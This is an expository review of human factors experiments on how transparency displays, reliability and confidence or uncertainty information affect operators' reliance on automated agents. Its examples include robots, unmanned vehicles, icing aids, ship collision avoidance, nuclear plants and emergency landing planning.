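A display that raises trust is helpful only if the robot deserves that trust, and comparing displays for the same robot can't establish whether it does. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that researchers had not yet examined how transparency affects people's performance when an agent is unreliable. The IMPACT experiments had included wrong recommendations, but always at the same rate. Wright and colleagues studied how the robot's reliability and transparency affected users' confidence and their perception of its reliability.

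*When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, the US Army's official summary of the study, reports that people's confidence in the robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it showed its reasoning. This is some evidence against Lee and See's idea that trust in a machine is less fragile when people understand its method.

Lower confidence isn't necessarily a fault in the display, because a robot that has just made a mistake has given people a reason to doubt it. An explanation that completely restored their confidence could be dangerous. Their doubt should be limited to situations like the one where the robot failed. If the robot mistakes tall grass for a wall and takes a long detour, a soldier who can see this in its reasoning should trust it less in tall grass and about as much as before on a road. An overall confidence rating doesn't show whether a soldier distrusts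 the robot only in tall grass or everywhere.

### What watching can show about reliance

Participants in the first two studies watched the robot and answered questions about it. They had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the researchers could not calculate how often people followed good advice or overruled bad advice. Higher trust scores cannot substitute for those rates, because a person who trusts the robot more might follow its bad advice as readily as its good advice.

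Watching the robot can still show whether a display helps people understand its behavior. If people can't say why the robot has turned off the track, they are unlikely to know when to stop it. A second task, such as looking for threats, can also show whether the display takes too much attention, if researchers report how many threats people miss with each version.

*Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) shows why studies should count the targets people find as well as collect their opinions of the robot. Participants worked with a simulated robot on a task similar to cordoning off and searching an area. Some robots only gave information, while others also asked for it. People rated the robots that asked questions as more likeable and more intelligent, but missed more targets when working with them. Answering the robot also reduced the number of targets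 they identified correctly when it gave information only about its own decisions, but not when it also showed what it predicted its human teammate would decide.

A more direct test of reliance would let participants stop or reroute the mule, and would have it choose a bad route on some legs. Researchers could then count correct and wrong rejections. Inaction would be harder to interpret, because a participant who does nothing may have read the icons and agreed with the robot, or may not have looked at the display. Researchers would need an eye tracker to tell which.

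## Catching wrong advice when time is short or reliability changes

Unlike the people who watched the squad robot, who received no advice, participants in a series of Australian experiments had to judge recommendations, often more than a hundred each. The researchers, from the University of Western Australia and the Defence Science and Technology Group, had them choose between Plan A and Plan B, much as in the IMPACT experiments, except that each plan was a single unmanned vehicle.

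The agent's errors also differ from those in IMPACT, where it lacked a fact that the operator had read in a message. Here it overlooks a fact that is already on the operator's map or gets a number there wrong, so an operator with enough time could ignore the agent and work out the answer.

### One trial, step by step

The steps below follow the task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), but the figures used here are invented.

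1. The map shows an aircraft, a ground vehicle and the path each would take to a search area. It gives three figures for each vehicle: time to destination, how easily others could discover it, and fuel use. Lower is better for all three.
2. Another window gives the importance of each figure for this mission. Time counts for 80 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, so in practice only time matters.
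3. The aircraft needs 20 minutes and the ground vehicle 26. The map also marks four hazards. Three lie off both paths, and the operator can ignore them. The fourth is a thunderstorm on the aircraft's path, which adds 14 minutes.
4. The agent recommends a vehicle, and the operator has up to 60 seconds to accept it or choose the other.
5. The screen then shows whether the agent and the operator were right.

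The ground vehicle is the right choice because the aircraft actually needs 34 minutes. The agent's recommendation depends on how it accounts for the storm.

| What the agent does | Aircraft | Ground vehicle | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 14 minutes | 34 | 26 | Ground vehicle (right) |
| Misses the storm | 20 | 26 | Aircraft (wrong) |
| Adds 4 minutes | 24 | 26 | Aircraft (wrong) |
| Adds 10 minutes | 30 | 26 | Ground vehicle (right) |

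In the last row the agent makes a mistake but still recommends the right vehicle. The researchers included such trials so that participants could not rely on rejecting every plan in which they noticed an error.

### What exposes the mistake

The operator cannot detect the mistake from the projected times alone. If the agent overlooks the storm, a projected time of 20 minutes instead of 26 looks like a good reason to send the aircraft. A projection is enough to reveal a bad plan only if it is correct and fails to meet a target the operator knows, such as an arrival in 15 minutes when the boat is due in 12. The missions in these experiments had no such deadline, so they do not test that case.

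The operator therefore has to compare the agent's working with the map. The displays differ in how easy they make this:

- With low transparency, the display shows how much importance the agent gave each figure. The operator has to add 14 to 20 without help.
- With medium transparency, bars also show the agent's final score for each vehicle. The operator may notice that the aircraft's bar still reads 20 although there is a storm on its path.
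- With high transparency, a symbol above the bar marks each hazard the agent included, next to the number it added or subtracted. The storm symbol is missing, which gives the mistake away without any arithmetic.

A wrong number is harder to notice than a missed hazard. If the agent adds 4 minutes for a storm instead of 14, the storm symbol still appears and the explanation looks complete. The operator will find the error only by checking the number against the map. The published rates combine missed hazards with wrong numbers, so they do not show how much harder wrong numbers are to catch.

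The fullest display also repeats the agent's conclusion by putting a green outline around the bar of the vehicle the agent rates better. When the agent is wrong, the outline may surround the wrong bar, and an operator in a hurry could see the outline and never look for the missing symbol.

All this depends on a correct map. If no sensor had detected the storm, it would be missing from both the map and the agent's explanation. Participants in these experiments could always see the correct facts.

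### Agents that are right 65 or 90 per cent of the time

Gegoff and colleagues divided 193 students and local residents into four groups. Each person made 120 decisions with an agent that had medium or high transparency and was right on 65 or 90 per cent of trials. Each agent's reliability stayed constant during the session. The experiment can therefore compare people who had more and less reliable agents, but it cannot show what happens when a reliable agent gets worse.

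Participants also had to say whether the agent's information was accurate. To score a correct acceptance, they had to choose Plan A when it was right and judge the information correctly. The table gives averages for the two displays and for the two agents, with a dash where the difference was not significant.

| | Medium transparency | High transparency | 65% agent | 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
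| Correct acceptance | 88% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |
| Workload (of 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 | – | – |
| Trust (of 5) | – | – | 2.30 | 3.14 |

With medium transparency, participants accepted correct advice significantly less often when their agent was less reliable, but with high transparency the agent's reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency prevented disuse of the less reliable agent.

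The strict scoring makes that conclusion less certain. A participant who accepted the right plan but overlooked a harmless mistake in the agent's information also lost the point. Low scores could therefore come from poor checking as well as from rejecting good advice. The same effect appeared in the 90 trials that were identical for both agents, which rules out a different mix of missions as the cause but does not show how much each of these behaviors contributed.

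High transparency did not help participants catch the more reliable agent's wrong plans. They rejected 65 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent under medium transparency. With the less reliable agent, participants given high transparency rejected 76 per cent of wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the more reliable agent examined its explanations less closely, but could not tell whether participants had not read the explanations or had misunderstood them.

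The evidence for this 11-point gap is weak. The gap was significant in a planned comparison, but the test of whether the effect of reliability depended on the display was not significant. Each participant also received at most 12 wrong plans from the better agent.

This experiment could test whether transparency improves trust calibration, which the IMPACT experiments could not, because participants rated their trust in both a good agent and a poor one with the same displays. They trusted the better agent more, but high transparency did not significantly widen the gap, so the fuller display did not make trust better calibrated. Participants may not have needed it to judge the agent's reliability, because the researchers told them roughly how reliable the agent was and they saw after every trial whether it had been right.

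### Higher stakes and less time

Operators might check an agent's advice more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an experiment where wrong choices on high-risk missions cost participants more of their bonus. On those missions, participants verified the agent's advice more often, rejected more of its wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

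Transparency did not make participants' decisions more accurate or change their workload. It reduced how often they verified the advice and removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-risk decisions. Checking less saves effort, but an operator who reads the explanation instead of checking the facts may miss a mistake that the explanation repeats.

Higher stakes do not always make people more careful. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of incentive with 73 students and an agent that was right 80 per cent of the time. They found no effect of risk on correct rejections or decision time.

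Time pressure is a harder problem because an operator may want to check the agent's advice but not have time. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, participants used the agent's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy and raised trust, but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

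Participants in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues had up to a minute for each decision, and their correct decisions with the fullest display took 13.5 seconds on average. A 12-second limit would therefore probably cut into the time people need to compare the display with the map. People did better with the display than without it, so it may still be worth having, but it may not make a 12-second decision as good as a 25-second one.

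Doing a second task alongside the vehicle missions also takes up time, and according to Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency has not reduced the harm from this either. This matters for control stations, where operators usually have something else to watch.

### Better discrimination or more agreement

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) has the clearest figures on whether transparency improves sensitivity (d′) or only increases agreement. The experiment was mainly about confidence information, and the figures below are for the 64 students who did not receive it. Their agent was right 75 per cent of the time.

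| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejection | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |

With the fuller display, people accepted more good advice and about the same amount of bad advice, so their sensitivity did improve. Out of 100 recommendations, 75 of them right, the fuller display would save four or five good plans from rejection, but the operator would still accept about seven bad ones. That is little help to a commander whose main fear is that a bad plan will get through.

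Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled six of their group's experiments. On average, high transparency improved correct acceptance and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It did not significantly improve correct rejection, and it made people more inclined to agree with the agent.

A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues on managing several unmanned vehicles had a worse result. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary, greater transparency made participants less likely to reject wrong advice, less able to tell right advice from wrong (lower sensitivity), and more biased towards agreeing.

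This experiment cannot be one of the six that Tatasciore and colleagues pooled, because four were earlier experiments that all found better sensitivity with high transparency and the other two were new. The pooled average therefore leaves out the clearest contrary result from this line of research. The average is good evidence about one family of displays, but weaker evidence that transparency improves discrimination in general.

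### Taking away the recommendation

People may miss errors because the agent has already given them an answer. To test this, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the recommendation from the information that usually comes with it. The 142 students saw either no additional information, the bars alone, or the bars with the agent's calculations. Each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. After choosing a vehicle, those who saw the bars also had to say whether the information was accurate.

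Students were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information when they had a recommendation. This supports the idea that people examine the agent's working more closely when they have to decide themselves.

Even so, students chose the right vehicle more often, and faster, when they had a recommendation. The additional information sped up decisions and lowered workload, but it significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when students also had a recommendation. It is apparently easier to notice that a bar is wrong than to work out which vehicle to send instead.

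A designer might try to get both benefits by showing the calculations a few seconds before the recommendation. The experiment did not test this, and the delay would use time that a hurried operator does not have.

### Getting operators to read the explanation

If people ignore explanations that are always on screen, they might read ones they ask for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. In one block of missions, participants could choose between low and high transparency for each mission.

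Participants chose high transparency on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it caused no delay and added little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it. Participants in the first experiment tended to choose it on missions they had rated as harder, which suggests that they used it selectively. But having the choice did not improve their accuracy compared with either fixed display.

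In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not improve accuracy, but higher transparency did.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) links attention control, the capacity to stay focused on what matters and ignore distractions, to how well people can use the extra information. If that link holds, a fuller display could improve average performance while helping some operators a lot and others hardly at all.

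Practice also affects whether transparency helps. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who used high transparency in their first block of 50 missions did no better than those who started with low transparency. In the last block, people using high transparency accepted more good advice, had better sensitivity and made correct decisions faster than those using low transparency. Evaluators who test a display for only a few dozen missions could therefore reject one that would have helped once operators had learned to read it.

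## Showing an agent's uncertainty and confidence

An operator who has time to check only some of an agent's recommendations needs to know which ones are doubtful. A display can show three kinds of doubt. In the harbour example, they might read:

- Uncertainty in what the agent senses: "The fog report is 50 minutes old."
- Uncertainty in the agent's forecast: "Drone B will arrive in 5 to 10 minutes."
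- Confidence that the recommendation is right: "There is a 90 per cent chance that Drone B is the better choice."

These can differ widely for one recommendation. The forecast above is vague, but the agent can be confident in its choice because the boat is 12 minutes away and Drone B will be in time even if it takes 10. If two identical drones were 7.0 and 7.1 minutes away, and the forecasts were accurate to within half a minute, the agent could hardly tell which would arrive first, although choosing the wrong one would delay arrival by only seconds.

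*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* explains why it matters to the operator whether an agent names a source of uncertainty or gives a confidence rating. An operator who reads that fog may slow a drone knows what to check but still has to decide how closely. A confidence rating suggests how much checking is needed but doesn't identify the problem to look for.

### Doubtful sensor readings

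*Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes threat evaluation as determining a target's intent, capability and opportunity. This depends on first knowing what the target is. In a 2014 experiment on uncertainty in sensing, Helldin and other Swedish researchers had fighter pilots classify targets with three displays. The first showed only text about the target. The second added an automated aid's suggestion of what the target was. The third also graphed the sensor readings behind the suggestion, with earlier readings and their uncertainty.

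The pilots classified the most targets correctly with the third display and trusted the system most, but they were no more confident in their own decisions. They also reported a slightly higher workload with this display.

The third display added the readings, their history and their uncertainty together, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. It is also hard to attribute the slower decisions to showing uncertainty, because pilots took longer with both the second and third displays than with the first, and the second showed no uncertainty. Considering a machine's suggestion apparently takes time in itself. The pilots expected an aid like this to speed up their decisions once they had trained with it for longer.

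Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, covers several domains and similarly concludes that transparency can improve operators' performance and the calibration of their trust, but may also increase their workload and decision times.

### An icing aid for pilots

Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses from the pilot, so a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display improved how pilots handled the ice, but with inaccurate information they did worse than pilots who had no aid, especially if they had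 the command display.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use an icing aid better if they could see how confident it was in each case. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid based on a neural network. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other saw a continually updated graph of the aid's confidence.

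Pilots who saw the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, which is better evidence of calibrated trust than a questionnaire score.

According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 per cent of the time when it was low. Many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was correct. If there were only two possible responses, a pilot with no other evidence would still be right three times out of four by doing this.

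### Students with a two-word rating

The 2024 experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested showing the agent's confidence in its recommendation, and found no overall benefit. It used the Australian vehicle task with a 25-second limit. With each recommendation, 67 of the 131 students saw whether the agent was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned in training that these terms meant 60 and 90 per cent.

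The ratings were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the agent was highly confident about 50 recommendations, and 45 of those were right. It was somewhat confident about the other 50, of which 30 were right. For the students who saw ratings, the last two columns of the table show decisions separately for high-confidence and somewhat confident recommendations.

| | No ratings | Ratings | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
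|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, in trust, or in how usable they found the system. The students did pay attention to the ratings, though, deciding faster and accepting more of the agent's advice, both good and bad, when it was highly confident. Their bias toward accepting advice changed, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly. Over all the missions, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

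A low confidence rating did not make the fuller display more useful, although the researchers had thought it might by prompting students to study the agent's working. When the agent was only somewhat confident, students rejected 74 per cent of wrong plans with low transparency and 75 per cent with high transparency.

The ratings could also add little for people who were already checking each plan. Under the signal detection model, an operator with a d′ of 1.9 and the best possible cut-off would make about 86 right decisions in 100 without ratings. Adjusting the cut-off perfectly for each rating would raise this to about 88. The students did not check doubtful plans more effectively, which would have been necessary for a larger benefit.

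Ratings may be more useful to an operator who can't check everything. The researchers note that earlier studies found benefits from alarms with a middle category, such as "potentially too high", when participants had a second task, but the students had only one. Bartlett and McCarley likewise found no benefit from strength ratings, odds such as 39:1 or percentages in a task where people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots.

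### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. A calibrated figure can still be useless if it is the same for good and bad advice. In the table below, each agent is right 75 times in 100, and the operator has no time to check anything. The operator accepts a recommendation if the figure is above 50 per cent and otherwise chooses the alternative, which is right whenever the agent is wrong. Agent B's ratings come from the 2024 experiment, and the other agents' ratings are invented.

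| Agent | Higher figure | Lower figure | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shows 75%, right 75 of 100 times | None | 75 |
| B | Shows 90%, right 45 of 50 times | Shows 60%, right 30 of 50 times | 75 |
| C | Shows 90%, right 63 of 70 times | Shows 40%, right 12 of 30 times | 81 |
| D | Shows 90%, right 63 of 70 times | Shows 70%, right 12 of 30 times | 75 |

Agent A's confidence figure is accurate but doesn't help the operator pick out the bad advice. Agent B's figures separate better advice from worse, but even its doubtful recommendations are right more often than not, so the operator accepts them all. Agent C's lower figure changes the operator's decision, which results in six more right decisions. Agent D separates good advice from bad exactly as well as Agent C, but its confidence figure for the worse group is too high, so the operator accepts 18 bad plans.

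This comparison also explains much of the difference between the two confidence experiments. The icing aid was usually wrong when its confidence was low, so pilots could improve by rejecting its low-confidence advice. In the other experiment, a student who rejected everything marked "somewhat confident" would have been wrong 60 per cent of the time.

The 50 per cent cut-off is right only if both mistakes are equally serious. If a wrong acceptance does harm A and a wrong rejection does harm R, the operator should accept when the chance that the agent is right is above A/(A + R). Suppose sending a convoy into danger does 3 units of harm and delaying it does 1. The cut-off is then 75 per cent, and Agent B's ratings become useful. Accepting everything leads to 25 wrong acceptances, or 75 units of harm. Accepting only the 90 per cent recommendations leads to 5 wrong acceptances and 30 wrong rejections,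 or 45 units. An experiment that counts both errors equally could therefore miss a benefit that matters to a commander.

### Confidence from learned models

The students' agent was simulated, so the researchers could make its ratings accurate. A working agent has to estimate its own confidence. A neural network that classifies aircraft typically produces percentages that add up to 100 across the types it was trained on. If it is shown another type, it still divides the 100 per cent among those it was trained on and may give a high percentage to a wrong answer. Developers can adjust the percentages to match how often the network was right on past cases, but the adjustment may fail when new cases are different.

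A language model can also state its confidence in words. It generates a phrase such as "90 per cent sure" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the phrase is not a separate check on that answer. Developers need to compare the stated figures with how often the answers are right, as they would for an aircraft classifier.

Checking an agent's stated confidence against its actual accuracy takes many cases. If an agent is right 45 of the 50 times it claims 90 per cent confidence, its true rate could plausibly be between about 79 and 96 per cent. A software update that changes the model makes the old results less relevant. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people need to recalibrate their reliance on AI advice when the system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information.

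Information that conflicts with an agent's recommendation matters especially when the agent lacks a fact. If a planner has not received the commander's latest message, as in the IMPACT experiments, its confidence figure does not account for that message, so the operator should give the message more weight than a high confidence figure.

### Numbers, ranges, colours and words

In their 2014 Army report, Chen and colleagues reviewed ways to show uncertainty and concluded that research had not clearly established which was best. They considered numerical probabilities confusing and suggested alternatives such as ranges. People have particular trouble with extreme probabilities. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks roughly fivefold. Some researchers found that people reason better with frequencies, such as "19 missions out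 of 20", while others found that people still made the same errors.

A range suits forecasts because the operator can compare the whole range with a deadline. If a boat is due in 12 minutes, "5 to 10 minutes" is clearly soon enough, but "5 to 15 minutes" may be too late. The Army report describes a 2013 air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues in which colours and symbols showed the spread of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading. This helped people more than the automated system's single probability estimate, whether or not the system also showed the logic behind that estimate. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly increase accuracy.

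Colour bands are quicker to read but less precise. Each band covers a range of values, so a source that is barely yellow looks the same as one that is almost red. Rovira and colleagues used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each type of information behind a recommendation was, taking account of sensor quality and the age of the information. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had the colours than among those who used the aid without them.

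Designers can also fade a symbol or surround it with a shaded aura, as on the squad robot's display. According to Bhaskara, a larger, fainter aura meant that the robot was less sure of a hazard's location. For predicted resource use, one solid red block and one faded block meant that use would certainly be at least low and might be moderate. An aura suits uncertainty about location because it covers the places where the hazard might be, but a soldier who hasn't learned the code might mistake a large aura for a large hazard.

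An agent can use words to give the cause of its uncertainty, as in "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", but words for degrees of confidence are vague. One operator may take "somewhat confident" to mean 50 per cent and another 80. The researchers in the 2024 experiment chose words to spare students the effort of interpreting numbers, but still had to teach them which numbers the words stood for.

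Combining several forms does not necessarily solve these problems. De Visser and colleagues designed a single icon whose panels, colours and positions conveyed five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. Chen and colleagues warned that operators would have too many combinations to remember, and that two icons with different meanings might look nearly identical. In general, they recommended using graphics for comparing uncertainties and giving users special training in what predictions mean, especially extreme ones.

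### Mission success or mission failure

Chen and colleagues also advised that military displays show the chance of mission success rather than the chance of failure. They based this advice on research into loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses and prefer the safe option when the same choice is described in terms of gains.

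Suppose a storm threatens six drones. One plan will certainly save two. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all six and a two-in-three chance of losing them all. On average, both plans save two. An operator who reads that the safe plan "saves two" will tend to choose it, whereas one who reads that it "loses four" will tend to gamble.

The argument for the Army's advice is that a display should not push operators towards desperate gambles. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that people process information about losses less effectively. But prospect theory predicts that success framing makes people more cautious, which would be a mistake if the risky plan would save three drones on average. Success framing therefore replaces one bias with another, and which bias does more harm depends on the mission.

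Other evidence in the same report counts against the advice. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people already give too little weight to possible bad outcomes, and a display that mentions only success could make this worse. Such a display also hides differences between very safe plans. Plans with a 95 and a 99 per cent chance of success look much alike, but the first fails five times as often.

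Showing both outcomes, as in "succeeds 19 times in 20, fails once", would avoid choosing a frame for the operator, though it takes a few more words. An experiment could compare all three versions by counting how often operators choose the better plan, using some missions where caution is right and others where the gamble is. Switching from numbers to graphics probably won't solve the problem, because graphics did not reduce loss aversion in the Army report's studies.

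### Why uncertainty helped with plans but not with the squad robot

People made the best decisions in the IMPACT experiments when the agent showed its uncertainty, but showing uncertainty did not improve people's awareness of the squad robot. One possible reason is that the auras described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* showed uncertainty about what the robot had sensed, not about how its journey would turn out.

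Bhaskara's description of the faded blocks complicates this explanation, because if participants also saw those blocks, they had information about the uncertainty of the robot's forecasts and still did not benefit. How the uncertainty was presented may also have mattered. The planning agent expressed its uncertainty in sentences as well as graphics, while people had to interpret the robot's uncertainty from icons.

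The clearest difference is that IMPACT participants could act on a doubt by choosing Plan B, while people watching the robot had nothing to decide. But having a choice is not enough, since the students in the 2024 experiment could also reject a plan and the ratings did not help them. Those ratings showed only that a plan was doubtful, whereas the IMPACT statements specified which part was doubtful. Researchers could test this explanation by letting people choose the robot's route and showing some of them an overall confidence rating and others the uncertain hazard.

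## Tests with pilots, navigators and reactor operators

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or local residents who had just learned the task. The exceptions, such as the fighter pilots who classified targets and the instructor pilots who flew with the icing aid, could compare the machine's proposal with what they would have done themselves. Ship's navigators, nuclear plant crews and airline pilots have also worked with displays that explain what automation is doing. Their tasks were civilian, but like military operators, they had to understand a machine's actions where mistakes can kill people.

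### An autonomous ship's next turn

Someone supervising a ship that steers itself has to know whether the ship has detected the other vessels and what it will do about them. Koen van de Merwe, of the Norwegian company DNV, developed a display for this job. According to his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the work began with observations of and interviews with 11 navigators. Five navigators then took part in design workshops.

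The display draws on a model of how the system processes information. Van de Merwe (2023) lists four stages: detecting a condition, analysing it, planning an action and controlling the action. For example, if a ferry approaches from the right, the system detects it, works out that the two ships will pass too close and that its own ship must give way, plans a turn to pass behind the ferry, and makes the turn.

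*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested the display with 34 navigators. The researchers created 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and asked the navigators to interpret what the collision-avoidance system was showing. The display had four levels of transparency, which determined how much of the following information the navigators saw. The ferry entries are invented.

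| Information | With the ferry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Give way |
| Planned action | Turn 30 degrees to the right in two minutes |
| Reasoning | The ferry is crossing from the right and will pass within 200 metres |
| Input parameters | The ferry's position, course and speed |

Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. At every level of transparency, complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and lengthened the time navigators needed to understand the system. But greater transparency cancelled out the effect of complex traffic on comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Some of that benefit may have come from reading the system's reasoning off the screen, but the navigators could still find and use that reasoning when they had more traffic to follow.

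Navigators took longer to understand the system's decision and planned action when the display also showed the system's reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful with such displays when time is short, as it often is in collision avoidance. A navigator who sees a ferry on the right and a planned turn to the right may already know the reason, and reading it would then only delay the next step. The reasoning would be worth the delay if the system had misclassified a moving ferry as anchored.

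The experiment can't show whether navigators would catch that mistake. Like the people watching the squad robot, they had nothing to accept or reject.

### Automation inside a nuclear plant

Nuclear plant operators work with many small automatic devices. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five kinds:

- Interlocks prevent certain actions when safety is critical.
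- Controllers regulate such things as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep values within the plant's operating range.
- Protections keep values within safety limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

If an interlock stops a valve from opening and the screen doesn't show the interlock, the crew may think the valve is broken.

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested whether making plant automation visible helps operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three experiments with licensed crews in full-plant simulators. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what the component-level devices were doing. In the third, an agent with its own displays took over the plant's operating procedures, and making it transparent did not produce the same benefits.

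Skraaning and Jamieson describe component-level transparency as a way to compensate for automation's hidden influence on the plant. Operators already understand valves and pumps, and the display explains why a valve behaves as it does. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a real case of such hidden influence. A faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the flight crew manual and the pilots' transition training, so the pilots had no way to recognise the system they were trying to counteract.

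An agent that runs whole procedures has much more to explain. Skraaning and colleagues say a 2009 experiment showed how transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. They cite the same paper for this experiment, which is probably the third of those above. Jamieson and Skraaning say the experiment's automation took the plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power, and operators helped when systems failed.

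Factors other than overload could also explain the result. The operators were unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled the whole plant, so they had to learn a new way of working as well as a new display. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, which makes the effect of transparency harder to isolate. Finally, the agent's information was on dedicated displays, which operators had to check in addition to their others. Placing the same information beside the relevant pumps and valves might have worked better.

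There may also have been little for transparency to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when operators had lost track of what the automation was doing. They used performance scores, video, interviews and the button presses of a process expert, who signalled whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, they concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. If the crews were already following the plant well, they would have learned little from an account of the agent's activities.

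Halden, the Norwegian research programme behind these experiments, has since turned to automation failures. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes scenarios in which automation keeps working toward its goal without detecting a fault elsewhere in the plant. A display of the agent's reasoning would look normal then. Operators take these tests individually, without colleagues who might notice that something is wrong.

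### Where to land after an emergency

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends an airport, a runway and a route when an aircraft can't reach its destination. The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned a test of it for Joseph Lyons, who had proposed the six models of transparency a year earlier. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, recruited 12 airline pilots, each with more than 5,000 hours of flying. The pilots compared possible landings in six scenarios around Denver, two with each of three displays:

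- The control display gave the weather, runway, route and airport facilities, but no assessment from the planner.
- The value display added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, such as 34 per cent.
- The logic display also gave reasons, for example that the crosswind on the runway was too strong for a safe landing.

Training had to make clear that a 34 per cent chance of success did not mean a 66 per cent chance of crashing, since a pilot who abandons an approach can usually try again.

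Trust was lowest with the control display and highest with the logic display, and only the difference between those two was significant. Ho and colleagues also examined the trust questionnaire's seven statements separately and found a significant difference on two. Pilots who had just used the logic display were more willing to rely on the planner's recommendations in future and to have the planner with them for a very hard task.

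The study also tested whether pilots followed the planner's recommendations when they shouldn't. In three of the six scenarios, pilots had information that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger was ill, but the planner took no account of passengers or nearby hospitals. Pilots ranked the five landings it offered, and the researchers calculated the correlation between each pilot's ranking and the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

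| | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and planner have the same facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot knows something the planner doesn't | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Pilots agreed with the planner significantly less when they had additional facts, which was the correct response. A good display would raise the figures in the top row and keep those in the bottom row low. The value display came closest. The logic display raised agreement in both rows, and Ho and colleagues suggest that its explanations may have been too convincing. However, the changes were not significant in either row. Each pilot had two scenarios per display, so differences between the scenarios could have produced the increase to 0.42.

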